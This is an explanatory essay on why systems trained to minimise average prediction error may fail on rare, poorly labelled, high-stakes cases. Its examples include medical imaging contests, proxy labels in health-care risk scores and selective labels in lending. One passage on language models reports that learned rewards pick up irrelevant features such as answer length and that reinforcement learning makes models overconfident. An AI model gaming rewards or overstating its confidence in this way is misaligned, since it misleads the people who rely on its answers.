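# Can systems trained to minimise prediction error be trusted with high-stakes decisions in rare, poorly labelled cases?

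## The question, and how prediction-trained systems learn

A prediction-trained system is a machine-learning model whose internal numbers (its parameters) have been adjusted to make its average error on past examples as small as possible. Many systems that read medical images, score loan applications or estimate the risk of reoffending are trained this way, and they often predict well on the kinds of case common in their training data. It is harder to say whether anyone should rely on them when the case is rare, the recorded answers for such cases are few or doubtful, a single mistake can do serious harm, and the people affected disagree about what a good outcome would be.

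Even a large collection of chest X-rays can contain very few examples of a rare disease. Holste, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, sorted 68,058 training images from a public US National Institutes of Health archive into 20 classes, one for images without any finding and 19 for diseases. The class without findings has 45,439 images. Pneumomediastinum, air that has leaked into the space between the lungs, has seven, according to the class counts in *GazeLT* (2025), a later paper on the same collection.

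Holste and colleagues found that a standard image-recognition network, trained in the ordinary way, did poorly on rare diseases. Tested on 30 new images from each class, it named the right class for 41.9 per cent of the images from common classes (more than 1,000 training images each) and for 1.7 per cent of those from the rarest (fewer than 100). Random guessing among the 20 classes would be right 5 per cent of the time, so the network had presumably learned almost never to name the rare diseases. The best remedy overall was to retrain the network's last stage on a sample in which every class had equal weight. This raised accuracy to 30 per cent for the rarest classes without lowering it for the common ones.

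Newer models still have this problem. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose first task was to classify 30 known findings, and gives detailed results for six top-performing teams. All six did worse on rare findings (0.1 to 1 per cent of cases) than on common ones (over 10 per cent). The best score was 0.47 on rare findings and 0.74 on common ones, on a scale where 1 means that every image with the finding ranks above every image without it. The winning team's result on even rarer findings (below 0.1 per cent) was an exception. It scored 0.83, while the other five scored between 0.04 and 0.38. But such a finding might appear in only one or two of the 1,400 test images, so the 0.83 may be partly due to luck.

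### Training by average loss

Each training example pairs an input, here an image, with a label, the recorded answer used to score the prediction. The model assigns a probability to each class the image might belong to. A formula called the loss function then uses the label to convert those probabilities into a single number, the penalty for that prediction.

Classifiers are usually trained with log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model gives probability p to the labelled class, the penalty is −ln p. The penalty is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 4.605 when p is 0.01. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so log loss penalises confident errors heavily.

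The computer then averages the penalties. For a model h, a loss function L and m examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), the quantity to minimise is

R(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

Statisticians call this the empirical risk. To lower it, the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats this with the next batch. Holste and colleagues allowed up to 60 passes through their images and ended training earlier when accuracy on a separate validation set stopped improving. The last step is to test the model on cases that played no part in training. Holste and colleagues kept all of each patient's images in the same set, since a model could otherwise score well by recognising patients.

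The usual theoretical guarantee for prediction-trained systems is that their average loss on future cases will, with high probability, be close to the lowest achievable, provided there are enough training examples and future cases come from the same source as those examples (Holland and Tanabe, 2023, *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*). This is useful, but it covers only the average. Holland and Tanabe list what it leaves open, including performance on minority classes and for under-represented groups, and resilience to rare catastrophes.

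A rare class can have very little effect on the average loss, as the X-ray collection shows. Suppose the model gives each of the seven pneumomediastinum images a probability of 0.01 for the right class. Together, they contribute about 0.0005 to the average loss over 68,058 images. If training raises the probability of the right class on every image without findings from 0.80 to 0.81, the average loss falls by about 0.0083. That small improvement reduces the loss some 17 times as much as learning to recognise all seven pneumomediastinum images perfectly would.

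### Calibration

A system that reports probabilities can be useful even when it is often unsure, if it is calibrated. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about one in ten of the cases given a probability of 10 per cent should turn out positive.

Minimising log loss tends to produce calibration as a by-product, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model states 70 per cent confidence on a set of yes-or-no questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them, lowering the stated figure to 60 per cent would cut its average log loss on that set from 0.696 to 0.673. Training that reduces loss should find such a simple correction.

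Nakkiran and colleagues also stress that calibration is always relative to a population of cases, which matters a good deal for rare ones. If a system gives each of 1,000 patients a 10 per cent risk of illness and 100 prove to be ill, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But those patients might include a large group of 900, of whom 72 are ill, and a small group of 100, of whom 28 are ill. The true rates are then 8 and 28 per cent, and the system understates the small group's risk by almost a factor of three. To be calibrated within a group, the system's probabilities must match the frequencies in that group alone. Training improves this only weakly when the group is small, because correcting the group's probabilities hardly changes the average error.

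A buyer also cannot assume that a system is well calibrated, even overall. In the 2026 contest, Dong and colleagues found that several systems that ranked images well gave probabilities far from the true frequencies.

### High stakes and long tails

A high-stakes decision is one in which a single error can do serious harm that is hard to reverse. False alarms and missed cases may not be equally serious. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pneumonia, where a missed case can kill the patient while a false alarm is an inconvenience.

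The long tail is the set of many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. If 200 conditions each affect one patient in a thousand, and no patient has two of them, a fifth of all patients have a condition that a doctor or a model rarely encounters. Writers on risk also use the term for rare losses so large that they dominate the total. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month, pays out little in most months, and faces claims of $25 million about once in ten years. The insurer's problem is the size of one kind of event, rather than the variety of rare conditions that a radiology department faces. A high-stakes decision about a rare disease can involve both problems.

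*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) made an early distinction between applications where minimising average error is enough and those where it is not. It defines safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown. Minimising average error is enough in what the paper calls Type B applications, such as choosing the compression level of a video stream or the top story on a news site, because errors do little harm, training data run to billions of examples, and the operator can experiment freely. In Type A applications, which include medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, errors do real harm, the training data may not resemble future cases, and the system may make only a few predictions.

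The small number of predictions matters because an average error rate describes performance over the long run. Over a million news stories, a model with a 1 per cent error rate will be wrong very close to 1 per cent of the time. Over 20 patients, it has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one error, in which case its error rate for those patients is at least 5 per cent. Varshney argues that the maximum error matters more than the average when a model will be used on only a handful of patients.

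His distinction is between applications, not models, which has become more awkward since 2016 because the same language model may now suggest a headline and then advise someone with chest pain.

### Language models minimise prediction error only in part

Large language models begin as prediction-trained systems in the strict sense. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model to give a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) defines the objective as maximising the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next, which is equivalent to minimising log loss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the size of its flagship model's training text as more than 10 trillion tokens.

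Developers then train the model further on feedback about its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching its models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Anthropic also trains Claude Opus 5 further after pretraining, and employs crowd workers who choose between answers to help improve its models. In other cases the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. The leading systems of 2026 are therefore trained only partly to minimise prediction error, and an argument about prediction error needs some adjustment before it applies to them.

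The worry about averages largely applies to reinforcement learning too. It maximises expected reward, which is an average over questions and sampled answers, so types of question that are rare in training have little effect on it. Poor rewards also create a problem similar to that of poor labels. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), reinforcement learning works where an exact checker exists, as for final answers in mathematics or tests of computer code. Elsewhere, including for medical advice about an unusual patient, developers rely on learned rewards, which pick up irrelevant features such as the length of an answer. Training on preference choices plausibly narrows the gap between the training objective and what people want, since the choices at least record what somebody liked, but that person is a crowd worker rather than the patient.

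Training after pretraining seems to worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that those with only pretraining were well calibrated across question-answering tasks, as long as they answered directly. Further training by reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewarding a model of 8 billion parameters for correct answers to mathematics problems made it more accurate but raised its score on a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. Benchmark scoring may be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. None of these experiments covered GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries, whose developers may have corrected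 the fault.

### The argument for distrust, and its rival

The argument against trusting prediction-trained systems with high-stakes decisions in rare, poorly labelled cases has four premises. Varshney's paper contains a version of each.

1. Training on average error neglects rare cases. They contribute so little to the quantity that training minimises that a model can ignore them and still come close to the optimum.

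2. The labels for rare cases are too few or too poor to correct the neglect. Seven images are few, and even those seven carry labels that a program extracted from radiologists' written reports. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, cites a review by a radiologist of about 700 images from this archive and one other. When a label said that a disease was present, it was right less often than the archive's documentation claimed, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points.

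3. What training minimises is not what the client wants, the client being the person or organisation for whom the decision is made. A loss function measures the distance between a prediction and a recorded answer. It does not count lives or years of illness. Clients also differ: in Varshney's example of a loan, the applicant wants approval, the lender wants repayment, and society wants fair treatment of protected groups. The usual loss function matches the lender's wishes.

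4. Nobody can tell in advance which cases will go wrong. A classifier usually reports low confidence near the boundary between two classes, and where training examples are dense that is a sensible warning. Where there are no examples, the position of the boundary reflects the model's built-in assumptions, and distance from it says next to nothing about the chance of error.

The argument depends on these premises together. If good labels for rare diseases were plentiful, a developer could give those diseases more weight in training. If the system could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, it could pass them to a doctor (abstention), and its weakness on rare cases would cause delays but little harm. The mismatch between the training loss and what people want from the system is a separate objection, which would remain even if every probability were exactly right.

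Defenders of such systems can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. They argue that people also err on rare cases, so a system need only do better than whatever would otherwise make the decision. If a radiologist misses four in ten cases of a rare disease and a model misses three, refusing the model leaves one more patient in ten undiagnosed, however the model was trained. Some places have no radiologist at all. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues note in *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail* that algorithms have already outperformed human experts in several areas.

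A model can beat doctors on the average case and lose to them on the rare one, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on which cases it covers. Holste and colleagues write that a trained radiologist can learn what a rare condition looks like from a few representative examples. However, their benchmark compares training methods and includes no human readers, so it doesn't measure how well a doctor would have done on the same images.

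## Rare cases and what an average conceals

The first premise is that training on average error neglects rare cases. People call cases rare for different reasons, and the premise is truer of some kinds of rare cases than of others.

### Three kinds of rarity

A familiar kind of case can have a rare outcome. People with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, have regular examinations in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. Very few of the images show neoplasia, the abnormal growth the doctor is looking for. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) reports on RARE25, a contest to detect it. The organisers scored entries at a ratio of one image with neoplasia to 100 without.

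A rare type is a kind of case that seldom occurs, such as an unusual fracture or an uncommon combination of illnesses, so the model has few examples to learn from. Pneumomediastinum is both a rare outcome and a rare type, since few chest X-rays show it and what those few show hardly ever appears in the model's training data.

A novel case has no counterpart in the training data. Examples include the first patients with a new disease and an image from a make of scanner that the developer never had.

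### Two models compared

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 10,000 common cases and 100 cases of a rare type. Model A gets 1 per cent of the common cases and 50 per cent of the rare ones wrong. Model B gets 1.5 per cent of the common cases and 10 per cent of the rare ones wrong. An error on a common case causes 1 unit of harm, and an error on a rare case causes 100.

| Model | Errors on common cases | Errors on rare cases | All errors | Total cost |
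|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 150 | 5,100 |
| B | 150 | 10 | 160 | 1,150 |

A has the lower average error, 1.49 per cent against 1.58 for B, but its errors do more than four times as much harm in total if a rare error is 100 times as harmful as a common one. The ratio could be far lower and B would still be the better model. B makes 50 more common errors and 40 fewer rare ones, so it does less harm whenever a rare error is more than 1.25 times as harmful as a common one.

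The ranking by average error also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If the test had more than one rare case for every 80 common ones, B would make fewer errors overall. Two hospitals with slightly different mixes of patients could test the same two models and reach opposite conclusions.

### How little a rare type affects training

A similar trade-off occurs with each batch of training examples. If a developer drew batches of 256 images from the chest X-ray archive, about 37 in every 38 batches would contain no cases of pneumomediastinum, so almost nothing in training would counteract an adjustment that helped the common classes but harmed that one.

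Log loss partly makes up for the small weight that rare cases have in an average. In an ordinary classifier, the size of the adjustment from each example is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right class. Take 99 common images for which p is 0.99 and one rare image for which p is 0.01. Together, the common images contribute 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, the same as the rare image alone. So once a model has learned the common cases, the rare ones begin to have a substantial effect on training, if it continues long enough and the model has enough parameters to treat them separately.

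Class imbalance, the unequal number of examples in different classes, also affects decisions based on a well-trained model's probabilities. If one image in 1,000 shows a disease, the evidence in an image must favour the disease by about 1,000 to 1 before the probability of disease passes 50 per cent. A model that always names the most probable class will therefore seldom name the disease, even if its probabilities are exactly right. Some missed cases result from this rule for turning probabilities into decisions, which a hospital can change without retraining the model.

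Lowering the threshold, however, also produces more false alarms, as one RARE25 entry shows. The contest's public training set had 3,095 images, of which 158 showed neoplasia. One team held back a fifth of the images, and its model classified 97.25 per cent of these correctly. A program that called every image normal would have scored about 95 per cent. The model caught 21 of the 32 images with neoplasia, or 66 per cent. When the team lowered the threshold far enough to catch 90 per cent, only 8.9 per cent of the alarms were genuine. Neoplasia was five times as common in the held-back images as in the contest's final scoring, where it appeared in one image in 100. At that rate and threshold, fewer than 2 per cent of the model's alarms would be genuine.

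Some of this has causes other than training by average error. Early neoplasia looks much like the tissue around it, and normal images are so numerous that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Memorising single examples

Large networks usually end up learning the rare examples in their training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that deep-learning systems typically reach 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on their training data, including mislabelled examples, even when their accuracy on new data is 50 to 80 per cent. Feldman argues that this close fitting, which traditional theory treats as a fault, is necessary when the population is long-tailed.

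The definition of memorisation compares two training runs, one on the whole dataset S and one on S without example i:

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on S labels i correctly] − Pr[model trained on S without i labels i correctly].

If a model labels an unusual photograph of a bird correctly 95 per cent of the time when the photograph is in the training set and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, the score is the difference, 0.75. The model has learned the label from that photograph, since the other photographs helped little.

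Suppose that a dataset of n examples contains just one from some subpopulation. That subpopulation may be so rare that it will almost never appear again, in which case learning the label is pointless. Or it may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case more examples will appear and learning the label will help. A single example is not enough to tell which is true, so a training method can learn the useful labels only by memorising the useless ones as well.

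Feldman's calculation assumes 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. In a sample of 50,000, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A method that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

This counts against the first premise in its simplest form. A system that ignored every rare type would have an average error well above the lowest achievable, because rare cases are numerous in total. But a system can still ignore any one rare type, even a deadly one, with little increase in its average error.

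Memorising is also fragile, because the model's answer for a whole type may rest on one example. If that example has the wrong label, the model will probably repeat the mistake on every similar case. A type with a frequency of 1/n also has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a training set of n examples, in which case the first patient of that type will be new to the model.

Limiting memorisation tends to reduce accuracy most on rare types of case. Differential privacy, for instance, restricts how much any one person's record can influence a model, a protection a hospital might well want. Feldman cites experiments in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on one standard image dataset and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on another. His theory explains why such losses can fall disproportionately on rare subgroups.

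The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that later theoretical work supports Feldman. It also notes that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theory's settings resemble typical datasets.

### Knowledge carried over from common cases

Feldman assumes that a model often cannot work out the label of an unfamiliar type from the rest of its data. Defenders of modern systems can reject that assumption, because a model with broad pre-training may have been trained on thousands of lung images and many written descriptions of trapped air before it is given its first image of pneumomediastinum. It would then need only a few examples, much as a radiologist does. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can be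 useful in combination. On this view, a model that had memorised one image of a rare implant and one of a rare fracture might recognise a patient who had both.

The objection is plausible, and RARE25 partly tests it. All eleven teams that completed the contest started from pre-trained networks, some trained on everyday photographs and others on endoscopy images. Several systems ranked images well, but Jaspers and colleagues report that for most of them, few alarms were genuine.

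Such a system can perform much worse on a different set of images. One team's model averaged an AUC of 0.946 on held-back public images and 0.771 on a separate development set. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with neoplasia above a randomly chosen one without, and guessing gives 0.5. The public training images came from two Dutch hospitals, while the organisers' private images came from twelve, all using the same make of endoscope. With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of the neoplasia, 1.12 per cent of the model's alarms on the development set were genuine, compared with about 1 per cent for flagging images at random at the contest's ratio of images with neoplasia to images without.

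The teams also disagreed about which pre-training helps. One did best with a network pre-trained on endoscopy images, while another found such networks worse than one pre-trained on everyday photographs. No team trained a network from scratch, so the contest cannot show how much pre-training contributed. The networks whose sizes Jaspers and colleagues give had between 23 and 88 million parameters, far fewer than the largest models of 2026, so the results don't show how well far larger networks would do.

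Retrieval, in which a system looks up similar past cases when making a decision, could make better use of the few recorded examples of a rare type of case, but it cannot find a case that no archive contains. The RARE25 teams all used ordinary supervised classifiers, so the contest did not test how well retrieval works.

Synthetic examples are a popular remedy, often made by blending real rare cases into new ones. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) explains that synthetic cases made only from the recorded cases add no evidence about the true risks, because anything they imply about risk was already in the records. They may still improve training by giving the rare class more weight. An image generator trained on other patients' data does bring in outside information. One RARE25 team used blended examples along with several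 other techniques and extra public data. When its system detected 90 per cent of the rare cases, about 1 per cent of its alarms were genuine, but we can't tell from this result what the synthetic images contributed.

None of these adjustments to the training loss helps with novel cases, because the training data contains no examples of them to weight. The first premise is true of novel cases, but averaging is not the cause, since counting every rare error a thousandfold would teach the model no more about them. Developers can try to detect such cases, for example by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes these detectors as effective on stark outliers. They are less effective on subtle differences in how an image was taken,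 which can make the model less accurate without being flagged.

### Failures inside a well-scored class

A developer can give a rare class more weight only if someone has labelled its cases, and many rare types have no label of their own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecorded subgroups within a labelled class. A model can fail badly on one of these subgroups while scoring well on the class as a whole.

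A worrying example is pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall. A model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays detected it with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Images with a drain made up 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 on these images and 0.77 on the rest. The model had apparently learned in part to detect the treatment, so it was less reliable for untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

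The same researchers examined a model that detected 98.1 per cent of hip fractures. It detected 91.1 per cent of cervical fractures, which occur in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90 per cent of fractures that were hard to see. Cervical fractures were 13 per cent of the total, but at these rates they accounted for about seven of the twelve fractures that the model missed.

Rarity alone does not explain these failures. How distinctive a condition looks and how well it is labelled also matter. In a third collection, X-rays of limbs that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal, only 11 per cent of the images contained metal hardware, yet the model picked these out with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 for abnormal images in general. It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which was present in 43 per cent. Hardware is easy to see, whereas joint disease is subtle, and the labels had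 marked only 60 per cent of images with it as abnormal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subgroups. Specialists can list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases, but this is slow and misses any subgroup they did not think of. A radiologist can look for patterns among the errors, as with the chest drains, but may overlook a subgroup with only a few cases. A program can group images that the model represents similarly and compare error rates between the groups. This third method worked quite well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 84 per cent of the low-error group and 17 per cent of the high-error group. It hardly separated the subgroups on the limb X-rays.

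Developers more often break results down by categories in the hospital's records, such as age or sex. That is useful, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always follow those categories. A model could pass every such check and still miss the untreated patients.

### Measures that change as events become scarce

Common measures of performance can be misleading even when a developer knows which event to look for. The following figures are for a detector that catches 90 per cent of events and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other cases. F1, a widely used score whose best value is 1, is the harmonic mean of the share of events caught and the share of alarms that are genuine.

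| Frequency of the event | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of never raising an alarm | Genuine alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98.1% | 90% | 90.9% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 98.9% | 99% | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

The detector distinguishes events from other cases equally well in every row. As the event becomes rarer, the detector's accuracy rises slightly but its F1 falls sharply. By the second row, a system that never raises an alarm would be more accurate than the detector. AUC would be the same in every row, so a reader could not tell from it that almost all the alarms in the last row are false.

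These distortions affect decisions, because institutions often set the alarm threshold at the level that maximises some measure. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that as events become rarer, maximising accuracy, F1 or several similar measures pushes the threshold towards one of its extremes. The system then always raises an alarm or never does. The proposed replacement is

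M = (share of events caught) / (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the institution chooses. A higher α expresses less tolerance of false alarms. Compare the detector above with a stricter setting that catches 60 per cent of events and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. With α at 0.9, M is 8.3 for the original setting and 5.9 for the stricter one. With α at 0.99, the stricter setting wins by 54.6 to 45.2. The frequency of the event does not enter the formula, so the choice stays the same however rare the event becomes.

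Whether that is an advantage depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed event always does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the institution should raise its threshold of evidence as the event becomes rarer. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this but argues that in fields such as banking supervision, the harm from a miss grows roughly in proportion to the event's rarity. That may be true of a financial crisis, but it is hard to accept in medicine, because a disease does not become ten times worse for the patient when it is ten times rarer. M, like AUC, also cannot show how many of the alarms will be false, because it leaves out frequency.

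### How many tests a rare failure requires

If a model's true failure rate is p and the test cases are independent, its probability of getting all n cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a model does get them all right, setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open. For small p, this bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

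To support a claim that a model fails on no more than one case in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000. The tests must also use the kind of case the claim is about. The long-tail study of chest X-rays used 30 test images per class, so even a model that classified all 30 correctly could have a true error rate of almost 10 per cent on that class. Pneumomediastinum is so rare in that archive that collecting 30,000 examples at the same frequency would require about 290 million X-rays.

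Drug regulators have long had the same difficulty. Clinical trials are too small to detect very rare adverse reactions, as *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* notes. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a given reaction, the trial rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. Most countries therefore keep collecting reports of reactions after a drug goes on sale, and the World Health Organization's database held 44 million of these reports in January 2026.

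The rule of three applies to a finished model with a simple record of passes and failures. Foo and Chang consider an earlier stage, when it is unclear whether the data contain enough events for anyone to rely on a risk model's decisions. Their method puts a band of uncertainty around the predicted risk for each kind of patient. It certifies a decision to refer if the whole band lies above the referral threshold, and a decision not to refer if the whole band lies below. If the band crosses the threshold, the method leaves the decision unresolved.

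They tried this on US birth records, using a model that predicts death in the first year from twelve facts known at birth, with an illustrative referral threshold of 5 per cent risk. One stopping rule required narrow bands and resolved decisions for at least 90 per cent of the whole population. It was met after 141,345 births, including about 808 infants who died. But most babies are at very low risk and easy to classify. Among the 2.4 per cent of profiles that might need referral, 56.8 per cent were still unresolved.

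A second rule applied the same requirements only to the profiles that might need referral. The data ran out at 300,000 births and 1,660 deaths before this rule was met, with 41 per cent of those profiles still unresolved. The usual measures did not reveal this. On births from the following year, the AUC was 0.852 for the model fitted to 141,345 births and 0.854 for the model fitted to 300,000, and both were well calibrated overall.

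Foo and Chang describe their bands as conservative, so a sharper method might certify the decisions sooner. A more serious limit is that their guarantee assumes the form of the risk model is correct. In a simulation where the model left out one curved relationship, every run that reached certification included at least one wrong decision among its 60 patient profiles. Still, the experiment supports a version of the first premise that covers testing as well as training. When a large majority of cases are easy, they can satisfy an overall criterion while the cases that matter remain in doubt.

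In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, drug-safety specialists Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) turn such lessons into guidance for buyers and developers of systems ranging from hand-written rules to language models. They warn against test sets in which the rare event is unrealistically common or that lack difficult examples of it. They also recommend examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains.

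Their advice also covers the people who use the system. In an interview for Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Norén describes a tool that flagged almost every duplicate report, but also a great many that were not duplicates. The reviewers became desensitised and missed real duplicates that the tool had flagged. He also says that generative models have made it easier to build a system for a new task, while testing it properly takes at least as much work as before. Some of that work is deciding what the right answers are, and Norén points out that even whether a report concerns a pregnancy, or duplicates another report, can be hard to tell from the information available.

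## Labels that are missing, indirect or disputed

The second premise is that the labels for rare cases are too few or too poor to correct what training neglects. Random errors in labels can do little damage. If a clerk mistypes one diagnosis in 20 at random, a model with enough data can still learn which patients are at greater risk, because the errors are no more common in one kind of patient than in another. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage, because the model learns the pattern too.

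### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a developer uses in place of the one that matters. The best-known example comes from US health systems, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

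Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of them at an academic hospital. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's risk score with the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and costs in the year the score was meant to predict. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

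At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict cost as a proxy for need, but because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with similar needs. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active illnesses than White patients but cost only 12 per cent more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

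The usual checks would have missed this, because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. A more accurate model of cost would have had the same fault.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information about each person can make a proxy more misleading. Its main example is a court that wants to know who will commit another offence but has records only of who was arrested again. Suppose police make an arrest for half of the offences in a heavily policed district and a tenth of those elsewhere. Someone with two past arrests has then probably committed about four offences if they are from the heavily policed district, and about 20 if they are from elsewhere.

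Suppose also that people in both places average eight offences, and that each person's next total falls halfway between their last total and that average. The person from the heavily policed district will then commit six offences, leading to three arrests on average. The other will commit 14, leading to 1.4 arrests on average. A model that uses the district as an input will rank the first person as the greater risk, correctly predicting more arrests even though the second person will commit more offences. A model without that input will rank the two equally, which is closer to the true order of offending.

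The paper's general rule is to leave out a piece of information if, given the model's other inputs, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which researchers rarely have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had 25,918 real arrest cases but had to simulate the offences.

One remedy is to use a better label. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the racial bias in the health-care algorithm falls considerably when the model uses health status as well as spending. Developers may be able to identify a poor proxy without having better labels for everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as candidate labels on 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of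 the available data. But someone must have recorded the better label for at least those patients. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest.

The failure that Obermeyer and colleagues found affected an eighth of their sample, so rarity did not cause it, but rarity makes such failures harder to find. A sample of 1,024 patients would contain about one person with a disease that affects one in a thousand. If that disease has no effective treatment, its patients may cost little however ill they are, and the check would probably miss this.

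### Selective labels

Sometimes the decision itself determines whether a label exists. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have offended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank breaks even when 70 per cent of its borrowers repay, and lends only to people with high credit scores. The last column of the table shows what the bank would learn if it also lent to one in 20 of the applicants it now rejects, chosen at random.

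| Credit score | Share of applicants | Would repay | Known outcomes after 10,000 applications | Known outcomes after 1,000,000 | After 10,000, with random loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 90% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 30% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A hundred times as many applications would narrow the uncertainty about high scorers from about ±0.8 percentage points to ±0.08. The bank would still have no outcomes for middle scorers, who would be profitable customers.

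A model might guess the middle group's repayment rate from the trend among high scorers. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simulated bank and the real distribution of US credit scores, which ran from 300 to 820. The bank lent to everyone above a starting score, trained a standard statistical model on the repayments, and used the model to set its lending rule. Starting scores of 650 or more led to rules that were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower starting scores could lead to rules close to the best possible one.

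Retraining on each new batch of loans may not help either. Many training methods change a model only in response to its errors on the recorded data. That data leaves out the good customers whom the bank rejected, so if approved borrowers behave as predicted, there are no errors to correct. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that under these conditions a bank that starts out too strict will stay too strict.

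Their solution is to give every kind of applicant some chance of getting a loan. The analysis then weights each outcome by the inverse of that chance, so a borrower who had a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 applicants. The bank can still accept everyone it expects to repay and leave only the remaining decisions partly to chance.

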